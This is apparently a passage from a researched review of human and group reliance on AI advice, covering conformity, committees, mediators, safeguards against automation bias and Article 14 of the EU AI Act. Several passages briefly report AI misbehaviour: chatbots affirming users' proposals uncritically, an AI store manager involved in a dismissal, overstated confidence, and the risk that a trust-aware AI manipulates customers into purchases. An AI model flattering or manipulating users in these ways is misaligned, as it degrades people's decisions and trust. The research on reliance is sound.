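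The result reverses if the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, because copying it then beats voting. A group that copies an AI that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. Copying also does less harm if the group's members already make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together. Suppose the five give identical answers on 27% of the questions and independent answers on the rest, and each is still right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. Their majority is then right only 80% of the time, so copying the original AI would not make them less accurate.

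The group would do even better if its members voted before seeing the AI's answer and used that answer only to settle 3–2 splits. If the AI's errors are independent of the members' errors, the group will be right about 88% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a related method on ten datasets where the AI was right 77% of the time. A person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. When the AI was right, this method reached the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often than people advised by the AI did. People seldom gave up an answer when correct advice contradicted it, whereas the second person had no earlier answer to defend. The method also let through some of the AI's mistakes, but these were much rarer than the AI's right answers.

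### Shared errors among medical trainees

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI affects shared errors. The researchers had 336 medical trainees in China judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. Some had an AI's help in a training workshop, some while diagnosing, some both times and some never. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers then calculated how every possible committee of three trainees from the same condition would have voted.

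| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help while diagnosing improved the committees more than it improved individuals, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. One reason is that the trainees' errors were already correlated without the AI, probably because most of them misread the same hard scans. Another is that trainees who had the AI's help only while diagnosing rejected 67% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, so its mistakes did not spread to everyone.

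AI help given only during training made individuals more accurate, but it widened the gap between the real committees and committees whose members made independent errors from 5.1 to 6.4 points. The trainees may have learned the same wrong lessons from the AI. The set included only five AI errors, so a different choice of scans could have changed these results.

### Does discussion correct the machine?

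The trainees' committees existed only on paper, whereas members of a real committee talk to each other. One member may notice the AI's mistake and warn the others, or may repeat it so confidently that they stop checking. There is little research on which happens more often. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju point out in *When in Doubt!* that most decisions outside the laboratory involve peers or groups, while most research on AI assistance has studied individuals.

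The limited evidence doesn't suggest that discussion reliably corrects mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions after a debate and then discussed them with other judges. In all-human groups, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people in groups that included AI judges, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change equivalent to one answer in 35. Average confidence rose by about five points in both kinds of group. A committee could therefore become more certain of an AI's mistake after a discussion without having examined it any better. But the AI in this experiment was a fellow judge, and people may treat an official adviser differently.

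*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used an AI to assess whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer by one standard, which requires equal accuracy for different kinds of defendants.

### Several AIs that agree with each other

People may also get advice from a group of machines. Psychologists say people conform to a group because they treat the others' opinions as evidence (informational influence) and because they want to meet the others' expectations (normative influence). *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) notes that AI agents lack much of what normally creates normative influence, such as empathy and authority.

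Experiments on whether people conform to groups of robots have had mixed results. Many copy Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one team found no significant conformity to robots, another did find it, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

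Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to separate the two influences. Sixty people played assistant doctors choosing between two diseases. They saw a symptom and the diagnoses of up to three human or AI colleagues. The symptom and the colleagues were each right two thirds of the time, so a human's diagnosis and an AI's deserved equal weight. Participants treated human and AI diagnoses as evidence to a similar degree but gave human colleagues some extra weight, which the researchers interpret as normative influence. This preference disappeared in a second study, where the advisers differed in accuracy. The colleagues were only entries in a patient's record, so participants were under little social pressure.

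In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. The participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes and dating, but five didn't improve accuracy further. The table shows how often participants who at first disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel switched to the majority's answer.

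| Task | Panel right, unanimous | Panel right, split 2–1 | Panel wrong, unanimous | Panel wrong, split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When one AI on a panel dissented, people followed the panel's wrong advice about half as often, but they also followed its correct advice much less. When the panel was unanimous, people could hardly tell good advice from bad. On questions about reoffending and dating, they changed their answers slightly more often when the panel was wrong than when it was right.

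Giving more weight to a unanimous panel is still sensible. If three AIs that are each right 70% of the time make independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time and a 2–1 majority only 70%. But the AIs in this experiment had learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The same problem affects anyone who asks three chatbots trained on much the same text the same question.

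### An AI on the team

An AI can also do part of a group's work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The published version covers 791 employees, who spent a day in mid-2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used AI rated the proposals. The table shows how far the average quality of proposals was above that of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

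| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to one with AI barely raised the average quality of proposals. The second person may still have helped produce outstanding proposals. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI. But the data can't rule out that pairs with AI did no better on this measure than pairs without it.

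In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, AI did not help people recognize good ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The paper suggests that chatbots tend to affirm what people propose, whereas a colleague is more likely to object. AI users still ended up with better ideas, because the five they chose from were better.

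### Who sets the group's language

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that included zero to 18 AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired members separately described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score. Over time the groups settled on a common description.

With three AI agents, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in all-human groups, and the agents seemed to adapt to how the humans spoke. With eight agents, similarity fell by 23%, as neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18, similarity recovered, but this time the humans had adapted to the agents. All-human and mostly human groups tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with 18 agents listed triangles and squares.

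The recovery with 18 agents is less impressive than it looks because the similarity score averages all 276 pairs in a group, and 153 of those pairs consist of two agents, which described the shape in similar ways from the start. The results also depend on the model, since the loss of agreement disappeared when the researchers used a weaker one in groups with eight agents.

### Mediators and coordinators

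An AI mediator helps a group agree on a statement without recommending an answer of its own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and held a simulated election to choose which ones to show the group. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

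Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals but other participants who had been trained and promised a bonus. The AI's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Members' views moved closer together after mediation, but not when they only exchanged opinions.

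An AI could produce agreement by ignoring minorities. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay, reports that the system at first represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, then gave minorities more than their share after the round of criticism. But the essay warns that such a system may misjudge the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. Agreement doesn't make a statement true, so we can learn little from these results about questions with a right answer.

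Some designers don't want an AI to try to change people's positions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instructs the AI not to argue for or against a policy, and not to try to make participants less extreme.

A machine can help a group coordinate without using language. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis had networks of people play a game in which each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck with one conflict left even though each player's choice looked sensible locally. Simple bots that occasionally chose at random helped groups solve the problem, because their odd choices pushed neighbours to try something new. The people didn't have to trust the bots or take their advice. A few unpredictable machines may therefore help a stuck group, but many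 machines that behave alike can take it over, as the 18 agents did.

### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's ideas while making them more similar to everyone else's. Suppose ten employees each propose a product with a 10% chance of success. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If AI raises each idea's chance to 15% but the ten proposals are versions of only three ideas, the chance of at least one success falls to 39%. The company would need at least seven distinct ideas to have a better chance than it had without AI.

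In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) reviews evidence of this kind of convergence. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories written with AI as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT clustered together. Moon and colleagues found that essays by humans added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The last result compares people with a machine, so it overstates the effect when people use AI for only part of their writing.

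In the experiment at Procter & Gamble, technical specialists working without AI proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists proposed commercial ones. With AI, that difference vanished. Individual proposals became more balanced, but the company could no longer count on its two kinds of specialist to think differently. The gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas stayed the same, which the paper presents as evidence against uniformity. But this doesn't rule uniformity out, because versions of the same idea can also vary in quality.

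The medical trainees are a better counterexample, because their remaining errors overlapped less when they had AI help while diagnosing. Convergence is also welcome when there is a right answer, since committee members who were always right would always agree, but it does more harm when a group is searching for something new.

### Who feels responsible?

Several people checking an AI can catch fewer errors than one person would if each leaves the work to the others. One careful reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors does better than five careless reviewers who each catch 10%, because the five together catch only 41%, even if they work independently.

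Some evidence suggests that people feel less responsible when they work with AI. According to Mikeda, participants in research by Anderson and colleagues took 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the control group. Chiang and colleagues found that groups were willing to give the AI more credit for correct decisions. But sharing credit with a machine that supplied the answer may be accurate, and neither result shows that anyone checked the AI's answers less carefully.

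Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign that people shift responsibility to AI. Participants rated their agreement that the AI was responsible for the outcome, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6. Average answers ranged from 0.97 to 1.72, and adding more AIs made no significant difference. One person who had predicted reoffending wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." But these participants decided alone, so they had no colleagues to share the blame with. Responsibility for the dismissal at Andon Market was harder to assign, because both the AI manager and people at Andon Labs had a part in it.

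### How a group's habits spread

A group's norms could make people accept a machine earlier or later than they would alone. Suppose each of ten colleagues will start using an AI once enough others do. The first needs no other users, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on, so all ten end up using it. If the second person instead needs two, the first remains the only user. A survey of attitudes would barely distinguish the two groups.

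Chen and colleagues report some of the few direct results on how resistance to AI changes with the make-up of a group. After playing a game, people rated how willing they were to adopt their partners' descriptions. In groups with up to 12 agents, they were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. In groups with 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. Across all groups, people were also more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's norm.

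The group seems to have worn down its members' resistance, though there are reasons for caution. Each group with 18 agents had only six people in it. Players won by matching their partners, so when most partners were machines, the best strategy was to speak like them. People in these groups also agreed less with the final description, so they seem to have followed the norm without approving of it. Workers might likewise follow an AI because their colleagues do, while privately thinking little of it.

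Norms can also slow acceptance or keep people alert. If an AI fails once in 200 tasks, someone who uses it for 100 tasks has a 39% chance of seeing a failure. Ten colleagues who each use it for 100 tasks and tell each other about its failures have a 99% chance of hearing about at least one. The baristas in Stockholm did something similar when they put their AI manager's strangest purchases on a shelf. If people in an office are too embarrassed to admit that they used AI, or that it fooled them, they can't learn about its failures from each other.

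## Which safeguards keep reliance in line with the machine's accuracy?

A designer can easily make people trust a machine less, for example by adding a stern warning to every answer. The warning may reduce over-reliance, but it may also lead people to reject more good advice. A safeguard improves decisions only if people gain more from rejecting extra wrong answers than they lose from rejecting extra right ones.

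Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and so gets 68 questions right (56 by accepting the AI's answer and 12 by rejecting it). With a warning, the person accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The warning cuts over-reliance by a third, but the person now gets only 67 questions right (49 + 18).

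### Explanations

An explanation should help people judge advice, because a wrong answer ought to come with a weak reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. About 100 people did each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review.

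On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. On both the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI in both cases.

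The book reviews were an exception. People did 5% better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried arguing for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, but did not become more accurate overall. Even explanations written by a person did not measurably help. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful with these explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only a confidence figure. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have chosen the explanations, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

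*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict before either using the verdict or asking for more research.

| What people read with the verdict | Used it when right | Used it when wrong |
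|---|---|---|
| Certainty figure only | 73% | 36% |
| Also reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Also reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the three groups could be due to chance, and all three were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score without clearly improving people's judgement.

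The documents may explain why people did fairly well without explanations. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier experiments that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. But everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they helped. Asking for more research also took participants no effort, while a real fact-checker would have to do that research.

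Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People also judged the documents by superficial signs. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment, separates three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and useful if it helps the reader do something better. An AI might classify a scan as cancerous because of a label that one hospital prints in the corner, but give an irregular shadow as the reason. A doctor who then checks the shadow is examining something that played no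 part in the diagnosis.

### Stated confidence

People can use an AI's stated confidence to decide when to follow it and when to rely on themselves. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and follows the AI whenever it states a confidence above 70%. On half of the questions, the AI states 90% and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it states 50% and is right half the time. If the person is equally accurate on both halves, they will be right on 80% of all questions, compared with 70% for either the person or the AI alone. If the AI instead states 75% on the half it finds harder but is still right only half the time, the person will follow it on every question and be right only 70% of the time.

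In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI's answers and its confidence in them did better than people or the AI alone. The researchers had first corrected the confidence figures on separate data, because the raw figures were a poor guide to the model's accuracy. No participants saw the AI's answers without the figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the figures.

People rely more on an AI's verdicts when it states high confidence, even if those verdicts are no more accurate. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels.

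The figures were also easy to misread. The AI judged the windmill claim to be false "with 31% certainty". The researchers calculated this figure from how evenly the model's internal scores were spread between the two verdicts, but readers could take it as a 31% probability that the claim was false, which would make the claim more likely to be true. Designers who show people a percentage should make sure that people will interpret it correctly.

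Overstated confidence can also lead people to reject good advice later. In one version of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI was right only about 80% of the time when it stated 95% confidence. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, and they had low trust in this AI more often than in one whose stated confidence was accurate. People who get such feedback can learn to correct for the bias, as they did in Li and Steyvers' experiment, but people who never learn the right answers cannot.

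An AI can also express doubt in words. Warren and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. Such phrases could also discourage people from accepting correct answers, so adding them to every answer would be no more helpful than a warning that always appears. When Warren and colleagues' AI gave detailed reasons for its uncertainty, some participants found the reasons contradictory and confusing.

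### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people do some work before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers, which were wrong for a quarter of the questions.

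In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the others, people had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three designs gave similar results, so the researchers combined them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The paper doesn't give the figures for when the AI was right, but they can be calculated from the other two columns.

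| | AI wrong | AI right (implied) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Effort required | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, requiring effort more than tripled the share of right choices and cut how often people followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have made fewer right choices when the AI was right. That drop, about 5 points on three quarters of the questions, cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the quarter the AI got wrong.

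The same measure would help more if the AI were wrong more often, or if its mistakes did more harm than rejecting a right answer. With an AI that is wrong on 5% of questions, the same changes would make people about 4 points less accurate (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5).

Participants were slightly less keen to use the system often when it required effort (3.62 out of 5) than when it didn't (3.78), but the difference could be chance. They also found the system more complex when it required effort. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, both trust and willingness to use the system fell clearly. This group also gained most on the strictest measure, which counted an answer only if both the ingredient removed and its replacement were the best ones. When the AI was wrong, their score rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance.

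When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. Customers who are given the choice may therefore switch the safeguard off. A chatbot that asks guiding questions might be a more agreeable way to make people think, but the month-long news experiment found only an association between such questions and later performance.

### Adapting to the user's trust

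Measures that apply to everyone make cautious people more cautious. Srinivasan and Thomason instead changed the AI's behaviour according to how much the user trusted it at that moment. If a participant's trust rating fell below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its next answer. If the rating rose above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. It might suggest bronchitis but mention symptoms that could point to something else.

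The researchers tested these measures with 30 lay people answering science questions and 20 doctors making diagnoses. Giving reasons for the advice when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and giving reasons against it when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Accuracy rose in both cases, so people weren't just accepting more or less advice regardless of whether it was right. Using both measures with the same people worked better than using either alone.

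They also tried this with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions.

| When trust was low or high | Ordinary AI | Adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (low trust) | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted (high trust) | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers that were right | 58% | 68% |

Schemmer and colleagues' two rates offer a check on this result. They are the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Across these moments, the two rates add up to about 1.17 with the ordinary AI and 1.32 with the adaptive one. Random switching would give about 1, and perfect judgment would give 2. People were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong with the adaptive AI, though still far from perfect.

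These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the AI's behaviour can change who counts as having low trust. If supporting reasons quickly restore some people's trust, the people left in the low-trust group will differ from those in the comparison group. When the researchers counted every disagreement, regardless of the person's trust, accuracy still improved in nearly all the experiments, but by less.

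A 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the answer saying that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance. Participants had already given a first answer by then, so the delay gave them little new to think about.

A real product would also need a way to estimate how much its users trust it, because asking them after every answer would soon become tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the AI's record and the user's answers. The best estimate correlated at 0.51 with people's trust ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

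High trust is also sometimes right. If an AI is correct 99% of the time, a user who trusts it completely has little to gain from hearing why it might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest judging trust against what the AI can do rather than against fixed limits. They also warn that companies could use information about users' trust to manipulate them. An AI that can detect a customer's doubts could use that knowledge to inform the customer, but also to make a sale.

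### Training and practice

Training has been tested less than its popularity suggests. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained in using AI still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

An experiment by He and colleagues with medical trainees comes closer to a test. Practising with the AI's help improved their later diagnoses both with and without it, so the practice may have improved their knowledge of lung disease more than their judgment of when to doubt the AI.

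Practice with known errors is promising because it gives people feedback they rarely get at work. Feedback and payment together helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles, and Li and Steyvers' participants learned from feedback alone. But those experiments tested people on the same kind of question minutes later, so they don't show whether an hour of practice would help a radiologist catch an unfamiliar error six months later.

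An employer could instead mix known errors into ordinary work. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer sees 50 cases a day. The reviewer will see a real error about once every 20 working days, too rarely to learn much or stay alert. If the employer plants an error in one case in 100, the reviewer will see one about every two days. The employer must correct the planted errors afterwards. It must also count how often the reviewer rejects correct answers, or it will reward people for being suspicious of everything.

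Planted errors would also show whether the review works, though the first estimates would be rough. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

None of the experiments described here tested regular work without AI as a way to preserve skills. The Polish doctors did some examinations without it, but nobody had planned these as practice. If doctors find growths in 28% of patients when they use AI and 25% when they don't, working without it one day in ten lowers the average to 27.7%. To make up for that loss, the practice would have to raise detection on the other nine days by at least a third of a percentage point. With scans, a hospital can avoid much of the loss by having the doctor read each scan first and running the AI afterwards.

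### Will the effects last?

Nobody knows whether any of these safeguards would still work after months of use. *To Trust or to Think* tested people for about 15 minutes, Bansal and colleagues for 13 to 16 minutes, and Warren and colleagues for about half an hour. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants solved 30 problems in one session, fewer than the 50 cases a reviewer might handle in a day.

Srinivasan and Thomason found one possible sign of habituation. Explanations helped less when the AI gave them with every answer than when it gave them only when trust was low or high. On the diagnoses, constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. The researchers suggest that people may examine opposing reasons less closely if they always see them. But constant supporting explanations also show people plausible arguments for wrong answers more often, which could do harm even if people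 read every word.

Warnings and explanations seem the most likely to lose their effect over time, because people can skip them without any visible effect on their work. A compulsory pause is harder to skip, but people can spend it looking at their phones. Requiring people to give their own answer first leaves a record, though someone in a hurry can enter a careless guess and then accept the AI's answer. An employer could discourage this by checking the accuracy of first answers as well as final ones.

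A safeguard that appears rarely should hold people's attention longer. It will improve decisions only if it appears when the AI is unusually likely to be wrong, so it depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. Safeguards built into how the work is organized may last longest. For example, a second person who judges the case without seeing the AI's answer can't agree with it out of habit.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

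European law will soon explicitly require companies to address automation bias. The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

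None of this applies yet to systems already classed as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the rules for AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

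One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

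Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that companies may treat the duty as a matter of notification. A developer could, for example, only add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because the law requires effective oversight. The drone experiments also suggest that notification does little. People usually gave way to a robot that had introduced itself as fallible, though the experiments had no comparison group without the warning.

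The duty also falls mainly on the companies that develop AI, but many causes of automation bias arise in the organizations that use it. A developer can change what appears on the screen but can't give a tired reviewer fewer cases. Organizations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement should include measures against automation bias, but the law doesn't say so explicitly.

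Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A developer who wants to avoid fines could therefore design a system that encourages people to reject its advice, even when the advice is right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep people in control, though the patients or job applicants harmed by that error might object to that choice.

Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision can't prove bias. A reviewer who approved an AI's mistake may have examined the case carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. Investigators would need to examine many decisions, or find indirect signs such as time stamps showing that the reviewer approved each case within seconds.

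Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the system fails the developer's test, but inviting one more woman would have reversed the result. A reviewer who let the list stand may have been biased towards the machine, or may have thought that such a small difference proved nothing.

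Some systems may escape the rules. Developers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can turn a system meant only to support a decision into one that in effect makes it.

Data protection law may cover some of these cases because it can apply based on what people do with a machine's output. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated an automated score as an automated decision because loans depended decisively on it, even though a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could fulfil its duties under Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

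They propose that the missing standards refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be more reliable, but they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.
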